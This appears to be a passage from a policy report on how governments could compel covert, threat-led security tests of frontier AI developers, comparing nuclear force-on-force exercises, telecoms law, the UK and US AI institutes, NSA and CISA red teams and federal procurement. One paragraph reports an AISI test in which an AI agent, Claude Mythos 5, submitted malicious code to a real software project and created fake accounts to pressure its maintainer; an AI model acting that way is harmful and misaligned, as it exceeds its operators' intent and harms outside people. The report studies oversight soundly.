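In the NRC's "force-on-force" exercises, mock attackers carrying weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets try to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop them. The plant gets weeks of notice, partly because a surprise attack on armed guards could get someone killed. A separate shift protects the site during the exercise, and NRC inspectors judge the outcome.

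The NRC ran an earlier series of these exercises from 1991, although no statute specifically required them, and tested each plant only about once every eight years. The attackers exposed significant weaknesses at nearly half of the plants. Even so, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, criticised the exercises in 2003 as unrealistic. Some plants used more guards than on an ordinary day, and some attackers carried rubber guns.

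In 2005 Congress made the exercises a legal requirement by adding section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. The NRC must evaluate security at least once every three years at each facility in the classes it considers appropriate, and the evaluation must include a force-on-force exercise. It must also ensure that the plant corrects any material defect in its guards' performance, which it can enforce with its ordinary powers to fine a plant or to suspend or revoke its licence. Every year it must report the results and the corrections to Congress in classified and public versions. The public version leaves out details that would help an attacker, including how a particular plant's defences failed.

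Mitch and colleagues studied nuclear security as one of seven US compliance regimes with lessons for AI. They found that a regime worked less well when it was weak in any of four areas: institutional capacity, security requirements, compliance checks or enforcement. Section 170D links compliance checks and enforcement unusually closely, because the agency that sees a plant's defences fail must also make sure the plant fixes them.

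### An attacker defined by law

The exercises test a plant against the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat. A public regulation outlines this threat, which includes well-trained armed attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyber attacks, but the attackers' numbers and weapons are secret. Section 170D requires the exercises to simulate the threat as far as practicable.

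CBEST has no pass mark, and a bank can always argue that its testers were unusually skilled or lucky. A nuclear operator can't make that argument as easily, because it has a legal duty to stop an attacker of a stated strength. A law for AI developers could set a similar standard. For example, it could require a company to protect its model weights against the attackers that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop, and set out the details in a secret annex. The annex would need frequent revision, because methods of breaking into computers change faster than methods of storming a building.

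The government also has to decide where the company's responsibility ends. NRC rules do not require a plant to provide specific protection against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. That is sensible for a power plant, which cannot be expected to fight off an army. The same exemption would defeat much of the purpose at an AI developer, because foreign states are among the most likely thieves and the armed forces cannot shield the company's network from them. A law could require the company to withstand most state operations and make the government responsible for helping it defend against the strongest.

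Industry may try to weaken the standard while officials are writing it. In 2006 the GAO reported that NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft description of the threat after the industry objected. The GAO did not conclude that the changes were wrong, but said they gave the appearance of being based on what the industry considered reasonable to defend against. The same could happen with AI, perhaps more easily, because a handful of developers know far more about their systems than any official does. Officials could guard against this by assessing the threat before they consult the companies about the cost of defending against it.

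### Attackers who work for the industry

The NRC does not employ the mock attackers. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply a national team of attackers. Wackenhut also provided the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants, so the team would often be testing the company's own guards. Wackenhut could lose a contract if those guards did badly.

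Members of Congress and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected. In January 2004, the Department of Energy's inspector general had already reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, where Wackenhut was the security contractor, had seen the attack scenarios before an exercise the previous year. The department could therefore learn very little from their success in that exercise.

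The industry had practical reasons for the arrangement, since convincing attackers need training and knowledge of how plants work, and people with that background often already work in nuclear security. The NRC required the attacking team to be separate from the plant's guards, and had its own inspectors do the evaluation. Congress left the arrangement in place in 2005, but section 170D requires the NRC to mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the results. Because the NRC decides which steps are necessary, the clause is weaker than a ban on companies attacking sites they guard.

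### Which tasks the two laws cover

Neither law covers all eight tasks equally well.

| Task | Telecoms: Communications Act 2003 | Nuclear: Atomic Energy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Select and compel | Ofcom may order a test by notice; the company can appeal | The NRC must test at least every three years |
| Approve scope | Ofcom specifies the test in the notice | The exercise must simulate the design basis threat |
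| Supply or check threat intelligence | No express provision in the testing sections; the NCSC advises | The NRC defines the threat by regulation |
| Set tester standards | Ofcom can describe the arrangements the company must make | The NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest |
| Oversee in secret | Ofcom can observe operations; nothing on secrecy from staff | The NRC conducts the evaluation, but the guards expect it |
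| Receive full results | Ofcom can demand documents and information | The NRC sees the results at first hand |
| Compel repair | Ofcom can order remedies for a breach | The NRC must ensure that the plant corrects material defects |
| Certify and share lessons | Ofcom reports to ministers on security and its use of powers | The NRC reports results to Congress every year |

Secrecy is the biggest gap in both the telecoms and nuclear regimes, and the financial rules remain the better model for it. The nuclear law is stronger on repairs, because the NRC must act on a material defect even if the plant has broken no rule.

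Fines and orders like those in the telecoms law could replace a licence. A fine based on turnover works against a large company, but a young AI developer may have a valuable model and very little revenue. If its sales were £20 million a year, a fine of up to 10% would cost it at most £2 million, which might be less than the cost of the repair. A fine of £100,000 a day would reach £36.5 million over a year and be much harder to ignore. For a company with sales in the billions, the turnover-based fine would be larger, so a law for AI developers would need both kinds. It could also copy Ofcom's power to order interim steps, which might include taking the model weights off a vulnerable system until the company had repaired it.

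The number of companies also affects how a regulator can staff this work. Ofcom's top tier contains only seven telecoms companies, so a regulator can evidently build a specialist security team around a small group. The NRC oversees more than 50 plant sites, enough to keep a national team of attackers in regular work. An authority that ran two AI tests a year could not keep such a team busy, so it would have to hire testers who earned most of their income elsewhere, quite possibly by selling security services to the same developers. A rule barring firms from testing companies they had recently helped to defend would therefore matter more for AI than for nuclear power. It would also be harder to keep, because few testers can convincingly imitate a hostile state.

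## AI security institutes as the testing authority

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, already employ people who understand frontier models and deal regularly with the staff who build them. But both rely on developers' voluntary cooperation, so either would need a statute to run threat-led tests. It would also have to hire or borrow people who know how intruders work, because both institutes' experience is in evaluating models.

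### Two institutes without powers

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Explaining the change to MPs, a minister said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). These are all harms that people might cause by using a model.

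AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). It has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has recruited these experts despite paying less than the private sector, and that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

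MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed this position in November 2026 in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI is not a regulator. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the company and the public body disagree about safety. Such a disagreement would arise after almost any threat-led test that found something expensive to fix. The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of powers to demand access to models and to halt their deployment. None of the ten concerns protecting developers against intruders, so a law that filled them all could still leave out threat-led testing.

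The government has not announced such a law. In a September letter to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) said only that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has the experts but no law to enforce.

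CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In 2025 the government refocused it on national security, including searching for backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to let the government evaluate their models before release. Under the voluntary framework that the White House completed in August 2026, officials can have a model for up to 30 days before its release. Stanciuc reported that the government had not settled how it would disclose the results, and that CAISI's head had resigned after three months.

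CAISI still had no founding statute in June 2026, when two members of Congress released a discussion draft that would give it one. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would license private auditors, receive their reports and ask for extra audits at any time. Large developers would have to hire these auditors, and the Attorney General could sue those that broke the rules. This would give CAISI a standing power to order audits, but the auditors would assess compliance and risk management, and the provisions DLA Piper describes do not mention covert attacks on live systems. The audit rules would also expire after three years. If Congress added a duty to take a threat-led test every three years, as DORA requires of banks, each developer might take only one before the rules expired.

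### Access by consent in September 2026

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI had usually tested such models before their public release. On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which relays the report, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended the request on the ground that "they're American companies" and said the government had the same policy for every new frontier model. According to Kelly, Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI twice in a month.

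AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The dispute therefore ended through diplomacy, and supporters of voluntary arrangements could fairly point out that a new statute would have taken far longer.

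A break of 17 days would do more damage to a threat-led test than to a model evaluation. An evaluator who receives a model late can still examine it, though the public may already be using it. A threat-led test can last a year, and the company has to cooperate throughout. If the company withdrew halfway through the attack, the testers might have found one route into its systems but not tried the others, and its defenders might learn that a test was under way. The authority would later have to start again against defenders who were expecting a test.

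The US government would also have more reason to object to a test than to an evaluation, because a British official who oversaw an attack on OpenAI or Anthropic would learn how to break into a company that Washington regards as a national asset. UK law could not easily resolve this, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond what the committee called the UK's "jurisdictional reach". Parliament could impose duties on companies that sell models in Britain, but a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay its British release. AISI could more realistically test developers' British operations, or oversee a joint test with CAISI.

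Relying on developers' consent for access had already failed once. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 AI summit. The MPs wanted the government to name the companies that had refused.

### How far the institutes could go today

An institute could be most useful in deciding what testers should attack. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, so it has a good idea of which ones would be most dangerous if stolen. It would know less about a developer's network, and might choose the right model as the target without knowing that a forgotten research server held a copy of the weights. To find out, AISI would have to ask for documents that a financial regulator could demand.

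There is no public record of either institute running a covert attack on a developer's own network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but it found them by evaluating models. That work gives its staff some relevant experience, since they must work out how an attacker would get round a safeguard, but it doesn't prepare them to judge whether an attack plan resembles what a foreign intelligence service would do to a company's employees and suppliers.

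AISI would rely on the NCSC for that. The two are already working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But Ofcom has had difficulty sharing information with the NCSC, which suggests AISI would need more than a friendly working relationship.

AISI could help set standards for testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it define what companies must be able to do to evaluate models in sensitive areas, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify those that qualify. The Bank of England and CREST divide the work in a similar way for CBEST. AISI would need a separate standard for firms that simulate attacks, because a firm that is excellent at testing chatbots may have no experience of breaking into buildings.

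A test manager must say nothing about a test to anyone outside the control team, but an institute's evaluators are used to discussing problems with a developer's engineers as they find them. The institute could solve this by keeping its test managers separate from its evaluators. If it oversaw two tests a year, each with a manager and an alternate as in the EU, it would need only about four people in these roles, plus others to assess intelligence and track repairs.

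It would also have to make sure that an attack did not affect outsiders. Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament, lists AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that reported AI agents going beyond what their operators intended that summer. AISI reported that in a July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI said that no harm resulted. If hired testers use AI agents to attack a developer, as seems likely, the test manager will have to ask how the testers will keep the agents within the agreed targets.

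The institute's own security would matter as well. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts on what could go wrong when a developer lets outsiders examine its models. The risks they list include theft of the model, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. They were studying private evaluators, but a government institute with access to several developers would be an even more attractive target for spies, which is another reason for it to receive redacted reports, as the financial regulators do.

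The authority must receive everything important even in a redacted report, but if testing depends on the company's consent, the company has some control over whether it does. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026). A company can have good security reasons for removing material from a public report, which is different from hiding it from the evaluator. A testing authority would still need a legal right to the full findings, because it could not otherwise tell why material had been removed.

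AISI is better placed to share lessons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in 10 other countries, and several of these institutes use AISI's evaluation software. If they all agreed on a common method for threat-led tests, a developer with offices in several countries might need only one test, much as a bank can show its EU attestation to authorities in other member states.

### RAND's plan for CAISI

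SAFE-AI, by Mitch and colleagues at RAND, is the most detailed proposal for turning one of these institutes into a regulator. Under it, Congress would pass a law rebuilding CAISI as an "AI Safety and Security Institute" within the Department of Commerce. The President would appoint a five-member board, subject to Senate confirmation, to oversee major policy and enforcement decisions.

The law would sort developers into tiers by how many floating point operations (individual arithmetic steps) they use to train a model. RAND's thresholds are illustrative.

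| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 10^26 | Defend against states; regular audits; government penetration tests; continuous reporting |
| 2 | 10^23 to 10^26 | Meet a baseline standard; yearly audits |
| 3 | Fewer than 10^23 | Register models; meet a baseline standard; certify own compliance |

The computing used to train a model is easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to what a thief would gain. Until 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given capability about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 a little over two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model in Tier 2 and avoid the government's penetration tests. To prevent this, the board could lower the threshold regularly or also include models based on their capabilities, which AISI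 and CAISI already have the expertise to measure.

Red teams from the NSA or the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could run the tests. Both agencies already test defence contractors for free. The red teams would report to the new institute, which would use the results to recommend improvements. RAND does not specify that the tests be secret from the company's defenders, or that anyone approve the intelligence behind them, so Congress would have to add both requirements to make the tests threat-led.

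A developer that failed an audit or broke a rule would receive a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, it could face fines, public exposure and an order to stop training or deploying its models. As in DORA and the telecoms law, enforcement starts with a breach. But one of RAND's example standards would require developers to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights, so testers who copied the weights while convincingly imitating such an attacker would have produced good evidence of a breach. The company could still argue that the testers succeeded only because they were given a leg-up, so the law should specify how much help they may receive before a finding stops counting.

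The suggested fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. RAND would also cap a company's total fines at a share of its annual revenue, for example 2%. At 2%, a developer with revenue of $1 billion would reach its $20 million cap after two days, after which the fines would give it no further reason to hurry. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the fines could keep growing for 198 days. The regulator would therefore depend on its power to suspend training when dealing with a company with modest revenue.

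RAND expects this plan to improve security more than its three alternatives would, but also to burden the industry more. RAND also says CAISI would need more staff and money to run it.

### The clauses a statute would need

RAND's plan covers much of what a US law would have to contain. A British law could borrow more from existing statutes, but would have to deal with companies based abroad. It would also have to name one authority, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in the UK.

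| Clause | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Establish CAISI by statute, with an independent board | Move AISI out of the ministry and give it a statutory basis |
| Duty to be tested | Apply it to developers above a threshold that the board can change | Apply it to developers that sell frontier models or hold weights in the UK |
| Scope | Cover staff, premises and suppliers as well as computers | Copy section 105O of the Communications Act, which covers premises and people |
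| Intelligence | Require the intelligence agencies to share what a test needs | Give the authority a right to the NCSC's assessments |
| Testers | Allow government red teams or approved companies | Create a register like the one for CBEST |
| Secrecy | Forbid disclosure outside the control team; exempt results from freedom-of-information requests | The same |
| Results | Entitle the authority to every significant finding | Add a power to demand documents, like section 165 of the financial services act |
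| Repair | Let a test finding trigger a corrective plan | Let the authority order repairs without proving a breach, like section 55M |
| Lessons | Publish combined findings without company names | Add power to recognise foreign tests |

AISI would need independence because its leaders are close to ministers. In September 2026 the government announced Dr Jade Leung's appointment as Vice-Chair of AISI (Cabinet Office, 2026), and she became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce at the same time. This closeness helps a research body because its findings reach people who can act on them, but it would be awkward for a body that might have to stop a company from training a model while ministers were trying to persuade the same company to invest in Britain.

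### Whether enforcement would end candour

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should become an independent technical body but not a regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, instead wants AISI to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models.

The main objection to giving an institute enforcement powers is that developers would stop speaking freely to it. Evaluators learn a lot from informal help, such as an engineer mentioning that a safeguard failed in an internal trial or suggesting a test the evaluators had not considered. If the institute could fine the company $10 million, the company would probably want a lawyer to approve every answer. The institute might then understand the model less well than before, even with a legal right to access it.

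This is a serious objection to giving one body both enforcement and model evaluation, but a weaker objection to threat-led testing itself. Testers can phone a company's helpdesk to find out whether it is careless, so they do not need the company to admit it. They do need honest answers when they agree the scope, and a company could conceal a weak system then. A power to demand documents and a duty on testers to report any attempt to steer them away from something would limit the damage.

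Experience also suggests that lacking the power to punish does not secure an institute cooperation. Some developers withheld their models from AISI in 2024, when it had no such power, and in September 2026 a request from the White House interrupted its access. Enforcement need not frighten developers either. Mitch and colleagues found that most of the seven US regimes they studied seemed to reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations, and usually gave companies a chance to fix problems first. A developer might trust a regulator with a long record to show such restraint, but a new regulator would have to earn that trust.

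Separating the staff, as the EU encourages financial authorities to do during a test, would help more. SAFE-AI would draw testers from the NSA or CISA and keep them separate from the institute that enforces repairs. But that institute would be a rebuilt CAISI, so the people who evaluate models would work for the enforcer, which is the combination the objection warns against.

It would be safer to leave the institutes as evaluators and give another body the power to compel tests and repairs. AISI or CAISI could advise that body on which models most need protection and whether a proposed test covers them. The law could bar that body from fining a company over information it volunteered during a model evaluation, except in cases of deliberate concealment or immediate danger. The exception would be hard to draft. An evaluator who came across an open route to the weights could hardly avoid reporting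 it, and developers would know that.

The Prime Minister's proposals leave room for either arrangement. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks effectively, and might work inside the companies. Embedded experts could learn where the weights are and confirm that the company had finished its repairs. They could not easily replace a covert test, because the staff would know who they were.

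Burnham said that his principles drew on conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him that "intervention is needed". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on governments in September to "pace the frontier". In the United States, OpenAI's Sam Altman visited the White House to discuss the details of the voluntary tests. This suggests that the companies would accept a larger role for government, at least in principle. But they were mainly concerned with how fast AI is advancing and how to control it, and a developer can sincerely want rules on both without wanting officials to send testers to break into its offices.

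## Intelligence-linked cyber agencies as the testing authority

The NSA in the United States and the NCSC in Britain have classified knowledge of how foreign states break into computer networks, and the US government employs teams trained to imitate those states. No other candidate for the testing authority has either advantage. But neither agency can make a private AI developer take a threat-led test. Both work only with companies that request or accept their help. Two White House documents gave the NSA a larger role in frontier AI in June 2026, but they did not give it the power to require testing.

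The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. GCHQ, the intelligence service that includes the NCSC, does both jobs in Britain. CISA is a civilian agency with no intelligence mission, but it works closely with the NSA and runs red teams, which attack a network to test it.

### Secret intelligence and longer attacks

A commercial threat intelligence provider relies mostly on attacks that victims or security firms have discovered. An intelligence agency also watches the attackers, so it may know about methods that no victim has noticed. According to Mitch and colleagues, some government red teams use this knowledge to copy highly capable state hackers, such as those of China and Russia. The US defence department's Cyber Assessment Program, for example, works with several intelligence agencies to build classified reporting into its test attacks.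 Such intelligence could help testers imitate the best state groups, which is where commercial testers are weakest.

Government teams can also spend longer on an attack. The RAND researchers found from commercial testers' websites that a typical engagement lasted two to three months. CISA once spent about eight months on a federal civilian agency, including nearly 200 days testing its defences as a sophisticated state attacker would.

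CISA published an account of that exercise in July 2024. The team got in through a web server that the agency had not patched against a known flaw, and separately by sending staff phishing emails. It then found unprotected administrator passwords, took over the agency's whole Windows network and moved from there into another organisation that the agency trusted. The defenders noticed nothing during the covert phase.

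None of those steps required secret intelligence. The exercise is good evidence for giving testers more time, but a commercial team with eight months might have done just as well. There is little public evidence of how much classified knowledge adds, because the agencies keep the results of the relevant tests secret. The NSA and GCHQ may also know less about recruiting employees than about hacking. The FBI and MI5 are mainly responsible for catching foreign spies who recruit staff, so a testing authority would have to consult them too.

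The US government already has a way to set standards for testers. The NSA certifies the armed services' red teams and US Cyber Command accredits them. Since at least 2022, the defence department's teams have worked with national laboratories and universities on tests designed for AI systems. In October 2023, the NSA and CISA published the ten configuration mistakes that their teams most often found in large organisations.

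Staffing is the main constraint. Mitch and colleagues at RAND report that government red teams struggle to keep people and face heavy demand from the armed forces. In March 2025 *The Register* reported a penetration tester's account that a cancelled contract had ended the work of a CISA red team of about 100 people. CISA replied that it had ended duplicate contracts but had not laid off its red team. The RAND researchers still concluded that the efficiency reviews of early 2025 had reduced the team's size.

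CISA's standing had not recovered by the autumn of 2026. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that the agency was missing from the government's newest AI security project. An authority that ran two eight-month tests a year would need at least two full teams. The United States could surely staff them, but only by moving people from other work or rehiring people who had left.

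### Testing only by agreement

CISA has much stronger powers over federal agencies than over companies. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553(b), it has a standing power to hunt for threats and weaknesses in civilian federal systems, with or without the agency's permission or advance notice. For everyone else, section 2209 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 (6 U.S.C. 659) lets CISA provide technical assistance "upon request". CISA began its eight-month exercise without notice, which it could not lawfully do to OpenAI.

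The NSA's defensive role comes from section 1.7(c) of Executive Order 12333 and National Security Directive 42, issued in 1990. These make the NSA's director the "National Manager" for national security systems, which are government networks that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work. A developer's research network does not become a national security system merely because the developer also sells models to the government.

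The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers free threat intelligence and penetration tests to private companies with a defence department contract or subcontract. The NSA reports the weaknesses it finds and advises on repairs, but the company decides whether to join and what to do with the advice. Some AI developers probably qualify already, since the defence department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

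Defence contracts impose some duties separately from these services. Under a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, a contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours and, if asked, give the department access to the equipment and information it needs to investigate. A contract can therefore oblige a company to let officials examine its systems, but a testing authority would need that access before any incident had occurred, which this clause does not provide.

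In 2023 the NSA set up an AI Security Center inside the Collaboration Center. The NSA now calls it the SI Security Center, after "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. It looks for weaknesses in AI systems, develops good security practice and works with industry. With these functions it could usefully advise a test manager, but they give it no authority over a developer.

Britain's position is similar. Section 3(1)(b) of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets GCHQ, and therefore the NCSC, give advice and assistance on protecting information. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 widened the group GCHQ may help to include any organisation or person it considers appropriate, in the UK or elsewhere. The NCSC could therefore help test an American developer, but only with the company's agreement. GCHQ can hack into equipment under a warrant to obtain information for purposes such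 as national security. Parliament did not create that power for testing defences, and the power does not oblige the equipment's owner to repair anything.

The NCSC also has experience overseeing outside testers through its CHECK scheme, under which it approves the companies that carry out penetration tests on government systems. It could set standards for testers of AI developers in a similar way, without carrying out the tests itself.

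### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order makes protecting American intellectual property from theft part of federal policy, but its main provisions on frontier AI concern what models can do to other people's computers.

Under Section 3, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models". The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its own model scored.

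This order also provides for the government's voluntary 30-day access to models. Developers give this access before they plan to release a covered model to other trusted partners, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order attaches no further duty to the "covered" label, and a developer can refuse access without breaching the order.

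Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It does not mention tests of a developer's security, and requiring such tests need not delay a release. Still, this omission does not authorise mandatory testing. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but the president would normally need a law from Congress to impose a new duty on private companies.

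According to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the voluntary programme also leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A law on threat-led tests could set lighter requirements for their developers, because nobody needs to steal published weights. It should not exempt them entirely, because an intruder could plant a backdoor in a model before its release, and thousands of users would then download it.

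The NSA has taken up its new role energetically. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking extensively with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part.

The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. It compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

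He also described how Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. These events suggest that an intelligence agency can influence a developer without a statute, perhaps because companies value good relations with the government. Building a testing scheme on that influence would be risky because companies could stop cooperating, as they could with the AI security institutes. A company that felt unfairly treated would also have no formal decision to appeal.

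VandeHei also reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal this encryption work, and said that the labs "secure and police themselves". If that is accurate, the NSA's close interest in the models has not led to regular testing of the companies that hold them.

### Partnerships with willing companies

The second document comes closer to threat-led testing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, is mainly about adopting AI quickly for military and intelligence use. Section 4(c) gives the secretaries of defence and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, working through the NSA's AI Security Center, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI.

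The partnerships "may" include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint AI red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The wording gives the agencies wide discretion. They could comply by sharing intelligence without ever running an exercise. A "joint AI red-team exercise" could be an attack on the company's network or an attempt to make a model misbehave, which is a model evaluation. "Joint" also suggests that the company's security staff would take part, in which case the exercise would not be covert. The listed agencies do not include CISA, which has the most experience of long attacks on civilian networks. The section does not require companies to fix weaknesses.

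The deadline fell on 3 October 2026, and little is publicly known about what the agencies set up. Defense One (2026) reported in September that the NSA was helping to carry out the executive order, but the report concerned the classified tests of models. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) had described secret safety measures and lawmakers' complaints that the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc". VandeHei's account in December concerned models and encryption research. None of these reports describes a joint attack exercise on a developer's network. The agencies may have held one in secret, but a developer's customers and competitors cannot assume that they did.

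Mitch and colleagues suggest beginning with "purple-team" exercises, in which government attackers and the company's defenders work together openly. The attackers show each technique, and the defenders check whether their tools detect it and adjust them. This could build trust with developers that worry about exposing trade secrets or users' data, disrupting their work or attracting more government scrutiny. But these exercises don't test whether the defenders would notice an unannounced attack.

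Constantin reported that OpenAI had hired people from the CIA, and that the chief executive of Strider, a security intelligence firm, thinks spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Former intelligence officers would be natural members of a control team, but they might have friends in government or hope to return to it. The testing authority should know about any such ties or hopes when it approves the team.

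### Federal contracts in place of a law

The US government can set many requirements through its purchasing that it cannot set through regulation. The RAND study sets out a scheme called SecureAI, under which developers would need a security authorisation before federal agencies could use their models. The White House budget office would issue the policy and procurement officials would write it into contracts, so Congress would not have to pass a law. An expanded version of FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, would run the scheme.

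The FedRAMP office would first decide how much harm a compromised model could do in its intended use. The developer would then hire an accredited assessor and submit a security plan. If the office was satisfied, it would grant an authorisation for a fixed period, such as two years. During that period, the developer would scan its systems regularly, report incidents and undergo further audits. The office could suspend or revoke the authorisation if the developer failed to fix a problem.

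| Use of the model | Security level required on RAND's scale |
|---|---|
| Personal or financial data, such as staff records | SL1 to SL3 |
| Law enforcement and critical infrastructure data | SL4 |
| Secret and Top Secret data | SL5 |

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach at the time. An office that applied SL5 strictly might have to refuse every developer, and one that gave exemptions would weaken the standard. The government could avoid both problems by authorising a developer that met SL4 and had an agreed plan for reaching SL5.

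SecureAI, as RAND describes it, would not produce threat-led tests, because it relies on scans, audits and an assessor the developer picks. A contract clause could add them by requiring the developer to accept a covert attack by a government team or an approved company, report every significant finding to the FedRAMP office and complete repairs by a set date. The clause would have to cover the network where the developer trains and stores its models. Mitch and colleagues point out that federal agencies can already reach frontier models through approved cloud services without the developer applying the full set of security controls to its internal systems.

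NSPM-11 adds a sanction in section 3(b), which directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. One of those policies calls for rigorous security testing of the AI that national security agencies adopt. In its advice to clients, *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements. An agency might eventually argue that a developer had shown the forbidden "pattern of conduct" by repeatedly ignoring test findings.

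But the same sanction covers matters unrelated to break-ins. Under the policies, no company should be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or stop them from using it. A developer in a dispute about military uses of its model might suspect that officials would use a bad test result against it. Developers would find it easier to trust a separate security clause with its own penalties.

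Procurement conditions bind only companies that want the contracts. Suppose a developer expects to make $200 million in profit from federal work, and fixing a weakness would delay its research at a cost of $500 million. On money alone, it would give up the contracts. Tucker reported that in August technology companies were offering ideas to keep federal contracts flowing, so the government does have leverage, but that leverage will be weakest when a repair is most expensive. A developer that sells nothing to the government could hold equally dangerous weights and escape the tests.

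The government may also hesitate to carry out its threat. NSPM-11 asks agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and lets them keep a contract for up to a year under a waiver. If soldiers or analysts already relied on a model, an agency would have good reasons to use the waiver. Buying from several developers, as the memorandum also recommends, would make it easier to drop one.

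### Who checks a secret standard

Critics objected to the NSA's role as soon as the executive order appeared. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who said the NSA would label models using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A company cannot refuse the label, even though it can refuse to hand over a model. Under the order, three agencies share responsibility for the benchmark, but the NSA's director makes the final decision.

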